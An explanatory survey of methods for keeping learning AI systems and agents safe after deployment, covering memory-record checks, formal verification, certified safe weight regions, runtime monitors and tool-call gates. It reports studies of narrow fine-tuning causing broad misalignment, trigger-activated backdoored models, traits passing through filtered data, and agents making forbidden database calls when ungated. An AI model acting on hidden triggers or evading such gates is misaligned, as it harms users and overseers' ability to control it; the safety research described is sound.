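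Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, treat a new record as provisional until it passes four checks. For the record "order 841 is eligible for a refund", they are:

1. The agent's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
2. The record is valid at the current time.
3. It does not conflict with a newer record or one from a better source.
4. It does not depend on a record that someone is withdrawing.

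These rules use only a record's status, source, dates and dependencies, so exhaustive checking becomes possible again. Li and colleagues enumerated all 5,530,160 states that a simplified version can reach with four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. They found no violation of properties such as "no active record depends on a withdrawn one". An earlier run had exposed a fault in which cancelling a transaction failed to withdraw the records that depended on it. The result does not cover larger memories or what an agent does after reading a valid record.

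In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), only text that the user typed or explicitly confirmed counts as trusted. The main model never reads any other content and can refer to it only by a placeholder. The researchers proved that if two runs have the same user input, random choices and displayed confirmations, the agent behaves identically in both, however much the hidden content differs. The proof assistant Lean checked the proof, which covers runs of any length.

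The theorem covers any language model because it depends on what the model can read, not on how the model reasons. However, "trusted" means "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". If a user confirms the lesson that refunds lead to high ratings, the agent can act on it, and the theorem still holds.

### Testing whether a lesson helps

Developers have to try a lesson to find out whether it works. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) does this for tasks with automatic checks. Suppose an agent has to find everyone aged at least 18 in a database and writes the condition "age > 18", which misses people who are exactly 18. The system restores the database, tries "age >= 18" and stores the correction only if the result improves. It also stores when the correction applies, which is when the request includes the boundary value. The verified correction would still be wrong for a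 request for people "strictly above 18".

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, look for such failures before they store anything. They write each lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to measure it. The agent then uses the lesson temporarily on three sets of tasks: ones it should help with, similar ones chosen to mislead it, and old ones the agent already solves. The system stores the lesson only if

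average gain ≥ η, failure rate on misleading tasks ≤ δ, and average loss on old tasks ≤ β,

where developers choose the three limits. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the system narrows its condition once and tests it again. The rate of harmful updates among those stored was still 3.6%.

If a lesson passes all of 20 randomly chosen misleading tasks, the developers can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 14% of such tasks. This statistical guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of tasks, which future users may bring.

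Tests run before a skill is stored can also be poor predictors of how well it will work later. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the results of such tests with the skills' performance on unseen tasks in a simulated financial market in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*. The two agreed only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance rules halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the stricter rules helped mainly by accepting fewer updates.

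Lessons can interact as well. An agent that retrieves three of its 200 stored lessons at a time could retrieve 1,313,400 different combinations, and testing each lesson when it arrives covers only the lessons stored by then. Mao and colleagues therefore check skills twice. When the agent writes a skill, a second model marks unsafe passages, which the system may delete or narrow. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk, and it retires skills that have repeatedly led to harm. This cut harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%.

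Removing a bad lesson may not undo its effects, because the agent may have written other records while following it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, but a repair has to cover the places where the same influence could become active again. Li and colleagues' system traces recorded dependencies and withdraws or quarantines the affected records. It can't find what followed from a lesson if the agent didn't record using it.

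## Models whose weights change after deployment

Developers can read, test and delete an agent's stored records one at a time. They can't check changes to a model's weights this way, because one step of training can alter every weight, and a single weight rarely has a meaning on its own. Developers still have to retrain deployed models, for example to handle a new kind of input or to close a security gap. Every possible setting of the weights is then a configuration the system might reach, and there are far too many to list. But some proofs cover a whole range of settings at once, using methods first developed for networks with fixed weights.

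### Proofs about a network with fixed weights

*Neural-network verification* determines whether a network meets a requirement for every input in a given set. A common requirement is that an image classifier gives the same answer when the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1/255. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Even if each number can only stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ variants.

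The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, refines the method that replaces each number in a calculation with a range. It bounds the output with linear expressions in the inputs and splits the set of inputs wherever the bounds are inconclusive (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). A simple example is a network with the output ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The requirement is that the output is positive for every x from −1 to 1.

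1. With plain ranges, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so the output is at least −0.4. This is inconclusive.
2. Split the inputs at 0. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the output is −0.5x + 0.1, which is more than 0.1.
3. If x is 0 or more, ReLU(x) is x, so the two terms combine to 0.5x and the output is at least 0.1.

Two checks have covered infinitely many inputs. Plain ranges would have failed in step 3 even after the split, because they don't record that both terms depend on the same x. Larger networks need many more pieces, but a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once.

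α,β-CROWN won the 2026 round of the yearly competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 problems on the main track, of which 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it by "vibe coding", which means directing an AI model to write the program.

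The networks in the competition vary in size. The networks in one aircraft collision-avoidance set have about 13,000 weights each. Some of their properties once took days to check, but the competition now gives tools 116 seconds for each. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but some of its problems change only one pixel, so the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The competition also includes two image transformers, which their proposers cut to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

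Verification can be slow even for networks trained to make it easier. On six such image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers of one competition counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Results very close to a limit can also depend on how a computer rounds numbers, since many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic.

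### Why an update voids the proof

All these calculations use the network's actual weights. If retraining changes the 0.5 in the tiny network to 1.2, the output at x = 1 becomes 1 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the requirement fails. A different update might leave the requirement satisfied, but the old proof can't show whether it did. Earlier test results have the same limitation, and test results are usually all that developers have for a language model.

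Developers who retrain a model have strong reason to test more than the behaviour they meant to change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before the retraining. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

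Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent a model appears to have in the training examples matters, as well as their content. They also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a trigger, such as a specific word, so a retest could easily miss the misbehavior.

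Inspecting the training data may not reveal the danger either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers collected number sequences written by a misaligned model. They discarded every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

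### How widespread the side effects are

The effect varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding test questions on the training subject. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. For example, if a model deceives in 20% of answers before training and 60% after, the score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The table shows four of the eight models.

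| Model | Average of all behaviours | Deception | Change in ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the bad answers were responsible, not retraining itself. Ministral's score may be high partly because the model lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method could adjust only some parts of its unusual design. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

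Training the eight models on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most earlier studies used, but it made the models more discriminatory, with a score of 0.18. Developers who retested with only those eight questions would have missed that change.

Other studies disagree on how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent effects in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and greater effects in larger models. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The apparent rapid recovery after retraining on good examples largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

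Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learn the intended task before they become misaligned, and stopping early avoids the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues followed one model through training and concluded that stopping early might not be enough, because the model was still improving at its task while misalignment grew. Developers can test at several points during training, but nobody can yet predict from a dataset and a model which unrelated behaviours will change.

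### A region of weights that is safe throughout

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid the need for such predictions. They compute a *locally invariant domain*, a region of weight values that all provably satisfy a stated requirement, and keep every update inside it.

An example model has two weights, 1 and −0.5. It multiplies each by its own input and adds the results. For the inputs 2 and 1, the output is 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The output must stay at or above 0.3.

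1. Allow each weight to move by up to 0.4. The first can then be anything from 0.6 to 1.4, and the second anything from −0.9 to −0.1.
2. Calculate the lowest possible output, which is 0.6 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.3. Every pair of weights in the region therefore meets the requirement.
3. Train the model on new data in any way. Suppose this gives the weights 0.4 and −1.2, with an output of −0.4.
4. Move each weight to the nearest value in its range. This gives 0.6 and −0.9, with an output of 0.3.

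Step 4, called *projection*, keeps every update inside the safe region, so the region contains every setting of the weights that the deployed model can reach. The guarantee holds for any new data and any training method, even if someone chose the data to cause harm. In the shuttle system, engineers instead had to prove that no rule leads out of the set of safe arrangements.

For a network with several layers, the program repeats this calculation layer by layer, which takes about four times as long as running the network normally. For a classifier, it then compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others. If the correct class scores at least 2.1 and no other class can exceed 1.8, every set of weights in the region classifies that case correctly. If another class could reach 2.4, the program counts the case as wrong, although the same weights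 might never produce both extremes. The share of cases that pass is a lower bound on the model's accuracy anywhere in the region.

A model that has to keep several old skills needs a safe region for each, and its weights must stay where all the regions overlap. If one region allows the first weight to range from 0.6 to 1.4 and another from 0.8 to 1.6, only 0.8 to 1.4 remains. Each additional skill can therefore leave less room for learning.

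### Enlarging the region

A region that contains only the current weights is always safe if the model already meets the requirement, but it makes learning impossible. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region they can certify. They combine its size and the requirement in one formula:

L = size + λ(δ − bound)

Here δ is the highest acceptable error rate, "bound" is the highest error rate the range calculation allows anywhere in the region, and λ is a penalty. The program uses *primal-dual optimisation*, which alternates between adjusting the edges of the region to increase L and updating λ, raising it if the bound exceeds δ and lowering it if the bound is below δ. The region therefore grows while λ is low and shrinks once λ has risen enough. The paper's printed update rules have both signs reversed for this formula and would shrink the region if followed literally.

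Accuracy is unsuitable for these small adjustments because it jumps whenever a case changes from right to wrong. The program instead uses the probability the model assigns to the correct class, which changes smoothly. It then checks the finished region against the actual accuracy requirement.

The largest region is not necessarily the most useful one. In the example with two weights, let r₁ and r₂ be the distances that the weights may move. The requirement becomes 2r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.2, because the first weight has twice as much influence on the output. Three regions use up this allowance exactly:

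| r₁ | r₂ | Sum of the distances | Area of the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

A program that maximises the sum would choose the last region and freeze the weight that matters most. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in real networks. The region kept growing over 1,000 steps of optimisation, but the networks learned a second task best within regions found early on. The program was apparently widening the ranges of unimportant weights while freezing those needed for the second task. They therefore save a region every few steps and choose among the saved regions later, for instance by projecting each update into the nearest one.

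Knowing something about future tasks also helps. In one test on handwritten digits, the model averaged 20% accuracy on a second task when the researchers did not account for that task in its region. They then used a small sample of the second task's data to identify the weights that task needed, and froze the other 82.5%. Accuracy rose to 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Without such a sample, freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised accuracy on the second to 39%.

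An earlier method, InterContiNet (2022), works in the opposite direction, starting with large ranges, which may be unsafe, and shrinking them until the model is accurate enough. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, it is numerically unstable and its ranges tend to collapse, which leaves the model unable to learn.

### From tested cases to future ones

The certified accuracy comes from a sample of cases, but developers want to know about all the cases the model will meet. If β is the acceptable risk of error and N is the number of cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the correction:

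accuracy on all cases ≥ accuracy on the sample − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 10,000 cases and 99% confidence, the correction is √(4.605/20,000) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points, so the region has to reach 91.5% accuracy on the sample to guarantee 90%. The correction is 4.8 points with 1,000 cases and 15.2 points with 100.

One correction covers infinitely many settings of the weights because the program tests them together. For each case, it checks whether every setting in the region gives the right answer. The sample then provides an estimate of how often they all do.

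This reasoning holds only if the cases played no part in choosing the region. When the program enlarges a region, it finds directions in which the weights can move without causing errors on the cases it is using. Some of these directions are harmless only for those cases, so the region will do better on them than on new ones. With a single case, the program could expand the region until that case was barely correct. The region would then score 100% on its sample but might fail on almost everything else.

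Developers therefore need separate data for training the model, fitting the region and certifying the result. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe their evaluation cases as held out from training, but their algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and compute the region. Anyone who follows the algorithm as printed would need a fresh set of cases to certify the result.

Choosing among several saved regions also requires a larger correction, because one may look good by luck. In the experiments on handwritten digits, a region was saved every 20 steps for 200 steps, which gives ten regions. To be 99% confident about all ten at once, developers would have to replace β with β/10, which raises the correction for 10,000 cases from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

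As with sampled prompts, the guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample. For example, even an unchanged model could fall below its certified accuracy on images from a new hospital scanner.

### What the experiments covered

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested their method on a small three-layer network that learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time, over 100 runs. The method generally performed about as well as others for avoiding forgetting, and unlike most of them, it guaranteed a minimum level of performance. In the hardest version, the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, and every method lost accuracy as the number of tasks grew. When the researchers used 15,000 saved cases to recompute the region after updates, their method outperformed an established one that also reuses old data.

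On a two-task version of this test, the full procedure took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds and InterContiNet took 70.

The remaining experiments used larger networks but allowed only a small part to change. For colour photographs, the researchers retrained only the final part of a standard image network after the first task. For text, they used frozen language models that turn a passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and trained one layer on top to detect hate speech or classify reviews as negative, neutral or positive. The hate-speech classifier learned from one dataset and then adapted to five others, and the review classifier adapted from English to other languages. The guarantees were far enough above zero to be useful, and the classifiers often learned the new task about as well as they did with an established method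 that offers no guarantee.

These results show that the method can work with a large model's embeddings, but not that anyone can safely retrain the model itself. The certified part is a classifier with a few possible answers, whereas the misalignment that Betley and colleagues observed appeared in free text after they changed the language model's own weights.

Depth is the main technical obstacle because errors in the range calculation can build up from layer to layer. Suppose a weight between 0.6 and 1.4 produces a number h in that range, and a later layer subtracts h from itself. The result is always 0, but the range calculation treats the two copies of h as independent and gives −0.8 to 0.8. The early layers may have to stay almost frozen to keep the final ranges narrow.

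Average accuracy is also a weak safety property. If a model is 95% accurate and the certified minimum is 90%, an update could make it wrong on every case from a group that makes up 5% of cases and still meet the minimum. Developers could set a separate minimum for that group, but they would have to identify it beforehand and collect enough cases. Certifying a region for coding accuracy also does not rule out emergent misalignment, because it does not limit the model's output on other subjects.

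### Which weights training could produce

A safe region defines which weights are acceptable. Developers can also ask which weights a training run could produce if some of its data were different. This matters when an attacker may have tampered with the data or when people have a right to remove their data.

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute a set that contains every possible result. For each training example, ordinary training calculates a gradient, which gives a number for each weight indicating how to change it. It averages the gradients over a small batch, multiplies the average by a step size and subtracts the product from the weight. For example, if a weight is 1, the step size is 0.1, and the gradients for that weight in a batch of four examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the new weight is 0.7.

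Now suppose any one of the four examples might be missing. Without the example whose gradient is 6, the average is 2 and the new weight is 0.8. Without the example whose gradient is 1, the average is 11/3 and the new weight is about 0.63. Every possible new weight lies between these two. In the next step the weight is a range, so every gradient becomes a range too, and the program carries both forward to the end of training. This again computes a reachable set by over-approximation, with one round for each training step.

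If an attacker could replace an example with anything, its gradient could be arbitrarily large, and the new weight would have no bounds. Sosnin and colleagues therefore cap the size of every gradient. With a cap of 6, replacing one example could bring the average down to (1 + 2 + 3 − 6)/4 = 0 or up to (2 + 3 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.25, so the new weight would lie between 0.575 and 1. These bounds hold only if the real training uses the same cap.

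| | Safe parameter region | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | weights that meet a requirement | weights that training could produce |
| New training data | anything | known data with a limited number of changes |
| Training procedure | anything, followed by projection | fixed starting weights, order of examples and settings |
| Effect on the model | may undo part of what it learned | none, unless gradients have to be cut off |

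The two methods could complement each other. If developers could show that every weight training could produce lay inside a safe region, they would know before training that projection was unnecessary.

The bounds on training can be very loose. Removing one example might raise the first weight as far as possible, while removing another might do the same for the second. No single removal does both, but the calculated ranges include that combination. The ranges become looser with each training step, and Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data. Their method typically increases the running time by less than a factor of two. They also formulate an exact version, but it is computationally hard to solve in general.

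### Reusing an old proof

After a small update, developers may be able to reuse part of the earlier proof. For the network with output ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, the hard part was finding where to split the inputs. Suppose an update changes 0.5 to 0.6. With the same split at 0, the output is −0.6x + 0.1 for negative x and 0.4x + 0.1 otherwise. Both are at least 0.1, so two quick checks complete the new proof.

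If the update changes 0.5 to 1.2, the output for positive x becomes −0.2x + 0.1, and the check fails there. The old split still saves work because only this half needs further examination. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that reuses earlier splits in a similar way. The tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

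Developers can also reuse the ranges for any layers that have not changed. If an update changes only the final layer, the ranges calculated for the earlier layers remain valid for the same set of inputs.

A third way is to use the margin by which the old proof succeeded. In the example with two weights and the inputs 2 and 1, moving each weight by at most d changes the output by at most 3d. The original output was 1.5 and must stay at or above 0.3, so any update with d up to 0.4 is safe. This is the same region as before. After a large update, or when the old proof succeeded only narrowly, these shortcuts may not help much. They are also of little use for leading language models, which have hardly any proofs to reuse.

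### Controllers that adapted in flight

Aircraft engineers faced the same difficulty long before modern neural networks. One of NASA's X-15 rocket planes had a control system that continually adjusted its *gains*, which determine how strongly the controls respond to an error. The gains have to be high at high altitude, where the air is thin and the control surfaces have little effect, and they have to decrease as the aircraft descends into denser air.

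On 15 November 1967 this aircraft went into a spin at high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered, but the control system then began to oscillate, and the oscillation prevented it from reducing the pitch gain as the air became denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams was killed. A fixed range of permitted gains would not have been enough, because a high gain that was acceptable in thin air was dangerous lower down.

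In the 2000s NASA tested neural networks that adjusted the controls of a modified F-15 fighter during flight. In one series of tests, engineers simulated a jammed tail surface, and pilots flew with and without the adaptation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that the adaptation generally improved the aircraft's pitch response but also introduced a tendency to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it. As with the language models, adaptation that helped with the intended problem also affected other behaviour. Such tests were possible partly because the aircraft could switch back to a conventional controller.

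### Approval rules for systems that change

Regulators have traditionally approved a fixed version of a product. Some now let manufacturers describe future changes and get them approved along with the product.

In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise changes to a medical device in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The agency recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks.

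For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays whenever hospitals introduce a new type of scanner. The plan could require the retrained program to detect at least 92% of cases in a fixed test set and to perform equally well for men and women. If an update fails either requirement, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that safe regions could be used in such plans. A manufacturer could use a region to show before any retraining that accuracy will stay above the limit, whereas the usual plan relies on testing each update afterwards. The FDA does not require a mathematical proof. With either kind of evidence, the plan can only cover effects that someone thought to include, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that it may miss important ones.

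The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, the article exempts changes to both the system and its performance that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and recorded in the technical documentation. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

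The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and then stay fixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, from "learning" AI, which does. Engineers can complete the safety case for a learned system before the aircraft flies and repeat the work for each new version. A learning system would need continuing assurance in service, because the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the original checks.

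## Verified limits around a part that learns

A safe parameter region limits how a learning component can change. Engineers can also let the component change freely, assume that it may output anything, and verify the fixed parts of the system that determine what effects its outputs can have. Retraining does not invalidate such a proof, because the proof does not depend on the weights.

### A verified fallback and a verified switch

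The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which may be a neural network
- a simple safe controller that can handle dangerous situations
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in control

Researchers originally proposed this approach for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while a system runs. Others later applied it to deep learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the aviation example of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system whose safe controller is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

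As with Strunk and Knight's fallback autopilot, the system has to switch while the fallback can still work. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the safe controller, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states from then on. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before the system leaves the set of recoverable states. Because the monitor acts only at intervals, engineers commonly shrink the set by the furthest the system could move in one interval.

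### When a car has to hand over

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 5, and the monitor makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. The safe controller brakes as hard as it can.

Braking from 20 metres per second takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres, but a monitor that waited for a gap of 40 metres would act too late. The gap might be 40.1 metres at one decision, and the learned controller could then accelerate until the next. The car would hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst that can happen before its next decision:

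1. At full acceleration, the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres in half a second.
2. Its speed rises to 21 metres per second.
3. Braking from that speed takes 21²/10 = 44.1 metres.

The total is 54.35 metres, so the monitor must hand over once the gap is below about 54.4 metres. For any speed v, the learned controller may stay in charge only if

gap ≥ 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/10

The proof, like the shuttle proof, uses an inductive invariant, which here is that the gap is at least the stopping distance v²/10 at every decision. If the learned controller stays in charge, the rule keeps this true at the next decision because it assumes the choice that takes the car furthest and leaves it going fastest. If the safe controller takes over, braking reduces the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount. The car therefore always stops in time, even if developers retrain the learned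 controller every night or it produces random numbers.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) applies this design to a set of formal safety rules for driving. The monitor switches to the safe controller when the car is about to violate a rule's safety condition, and it can switch back once the condition holds again. The system's safety depends only on the monitor and the safe controller.

The guarantee also depends on the physical model. If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 3 metres per second squared, a car that hands over at 54.35 metres could still hit the obstacle at 13 metres per second. The threshold should have been 83.75 metres. If the sensor can overstate the gap by 2 metres, the threshold has to be 2 metres higher. The monitor and the safe controller must also run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only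 against faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes the monitor or the safe controller removes the guarantee.

Engineers can choose cautious values, but a car that always assumes wet roads will hand over about 29 metres too early on dry ones. A monitor that checks each proposed action can restore some of the lost freedom. For example, if the learned controller proposes to hold the car's speed, a gap of 10 + 40 = 50 metres is enough.

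### Removing unsafe actions

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. A *shield* is a filter that removes unsafe actions before the program can take them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives an algorithm that computes a shield from a temporal-logic specification and an approximate model of the environment. The shield does not depend on the program's internal workings.

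For example, suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall along a row of cells. At each step it lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, up to a maximum of 3, and then moves that many cells. The program first finds the *losing* states, from which a crash is unavoidable:

1. With no free cells ahead at speed 2 or 3, or one free cell at speed 3, the vehicle crashes at once even if it brakes.
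2. With two free cells at speed 3, braking leaves no free cells at speed 2, which is already a losing state.
3. A further round finds no more.

The shield removes every action that leads to a losing state. At speed 2 with five free cells, it removes acceleration, which would leave two free cells at speed 3. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow this action, because the vehicle does not crash until two steps later.

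Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, address the same difficulty by changing the controller instead of filtering it. When their program finds an unsafe reachable state, it searches for a safe alternative action. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again. It then alters the controller only in the regions where it found a problem. The method repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, but each resulting proof applies only to the repaired controller, so retraining would void it.

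Building a shield requires a model of which actions are unsafe and when. The 2017 paper acknowledges this requirement as the main downside of shielding but argues that it is unavoidable when the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also improved learning.

### Treating a language model's choice as arbitrary

A language-model agent moves money or deletes files through tool calls, which ordinary software carries out. As with the earlier rule against unapproved refunds, engineers can let the model choose any call and check only what that software allows.

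Suppose a customer-service agent can look up whether a claim is approved, ask the customer to confirm, or issue a refund. The software pays a refund only once, and only after both approval and confirmation. Whether the claim is approved, confirmed, and refunded gives eight possible states. If approvals and confirmations cannot be withdrawn, the system can reach five of them: the four combinations of approval and confirmation before a refund, and the state in which all three are true. The property AG(refunded → approved ∧ confirmed) therefore holds. This result does not depend on which of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts the model read, because each leads to one of the same three actions.

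Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate of this kind in the proof assistant Lean. It allows a tool call if and only if all of the following are true:

- at least one rule permits the call
- every requirement that applies to it holds
- no prohibition applies to it
- none of the checks ended in an error

Because of the last condition, missing data blocks a call. A requirement can refer to past events, as in "the agent has already read this order". The gate takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of events, so the model cannot meet a requirement by writing that the customer agreed. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history, the gate allows a call only if the policy, as interpreted in temporal logic, allows it.

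In simulated customer-service tasks, agents using five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database when they ran without the gate, and none when they ran with it.

Permissions also change over time, and widening one can block a sequence of actions that was allowed before. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the system searches these permissions in that order. If the first permission is widened to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission and can no longer delete B, though it can delete A again. Their program checks whether a revision preserves every sequence of calls that the old permissions allowed. In a test set of 51 revisions, it approved all 21 that did and none of the 30 that did not.

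### Checking the plan before the agent runs

A gate judges calls one at a time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, instead check an agent's *workflow*, the written plan of its steps. They do this in three layers:

1. The structural layer checks that the agent can reach every step and that no step reads a variable nothing has produced.
2. The semantic layer gives each step preconditions, which it needs, and postconditions, which it should establish. Lean then proves that the earlier steps supply what each later step needs.
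3. The third layer compares the record of an actual run with these conditions to locate the step that failed. It uses Lean, other programs and, for conditions stated only in words, a language model.

The second layer found one workflow in which a step had to verify a repair using evidence from earlier steps, although the system ran each step without the earlier conversation.

This layer assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets the step's postconditions. Wang and colleagues call this assumption LLMExec. It is almost the opposite of treating the model's output as arbitrary. A workflow that passes is proved to be a consistent plan, but the model can still carry out a step badly.

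Consistent plans worked better. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they compared three workflows that passed with three that failed, using five other models to run them. On hard programming problems, agents solved 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. On questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each benchmark used only six workflows, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

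Language models also wrote the preconditions and postconditions. A manual check found errors in 36 of 1,460, and correcting them changed no verdict.

The researchers also used the third layer's findings to revise workflows that had passed but then failed on a particular problem. This raised the share of programming problems solved by 7.5 percentage points, although the agents also got another attempt and could use the results of failed tests.

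### Turning written rules into checkable ones

Organisations usually write their rules in ordinary language, and if a rule is mistranslated into a formal language, a proof about it gives false assurance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies this translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. These models are old and planning problems differ from permission rules, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would translate a refund policy.

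In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules. One language model drafts the rules. Ordinary software then checks them for errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model judges whether they match the original text. The drafting model revises the rules until they pass.

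Mondl and colleagues applied this to an 88-rule policy for medical-record agents, for which earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 rules. The generated rules covered more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. In a replay of one set of recorded runs, the generated rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. But a rule that banned every change would also have blocked all 89, and Mondl's team did not measure how much legitimate work their rules would prevent.

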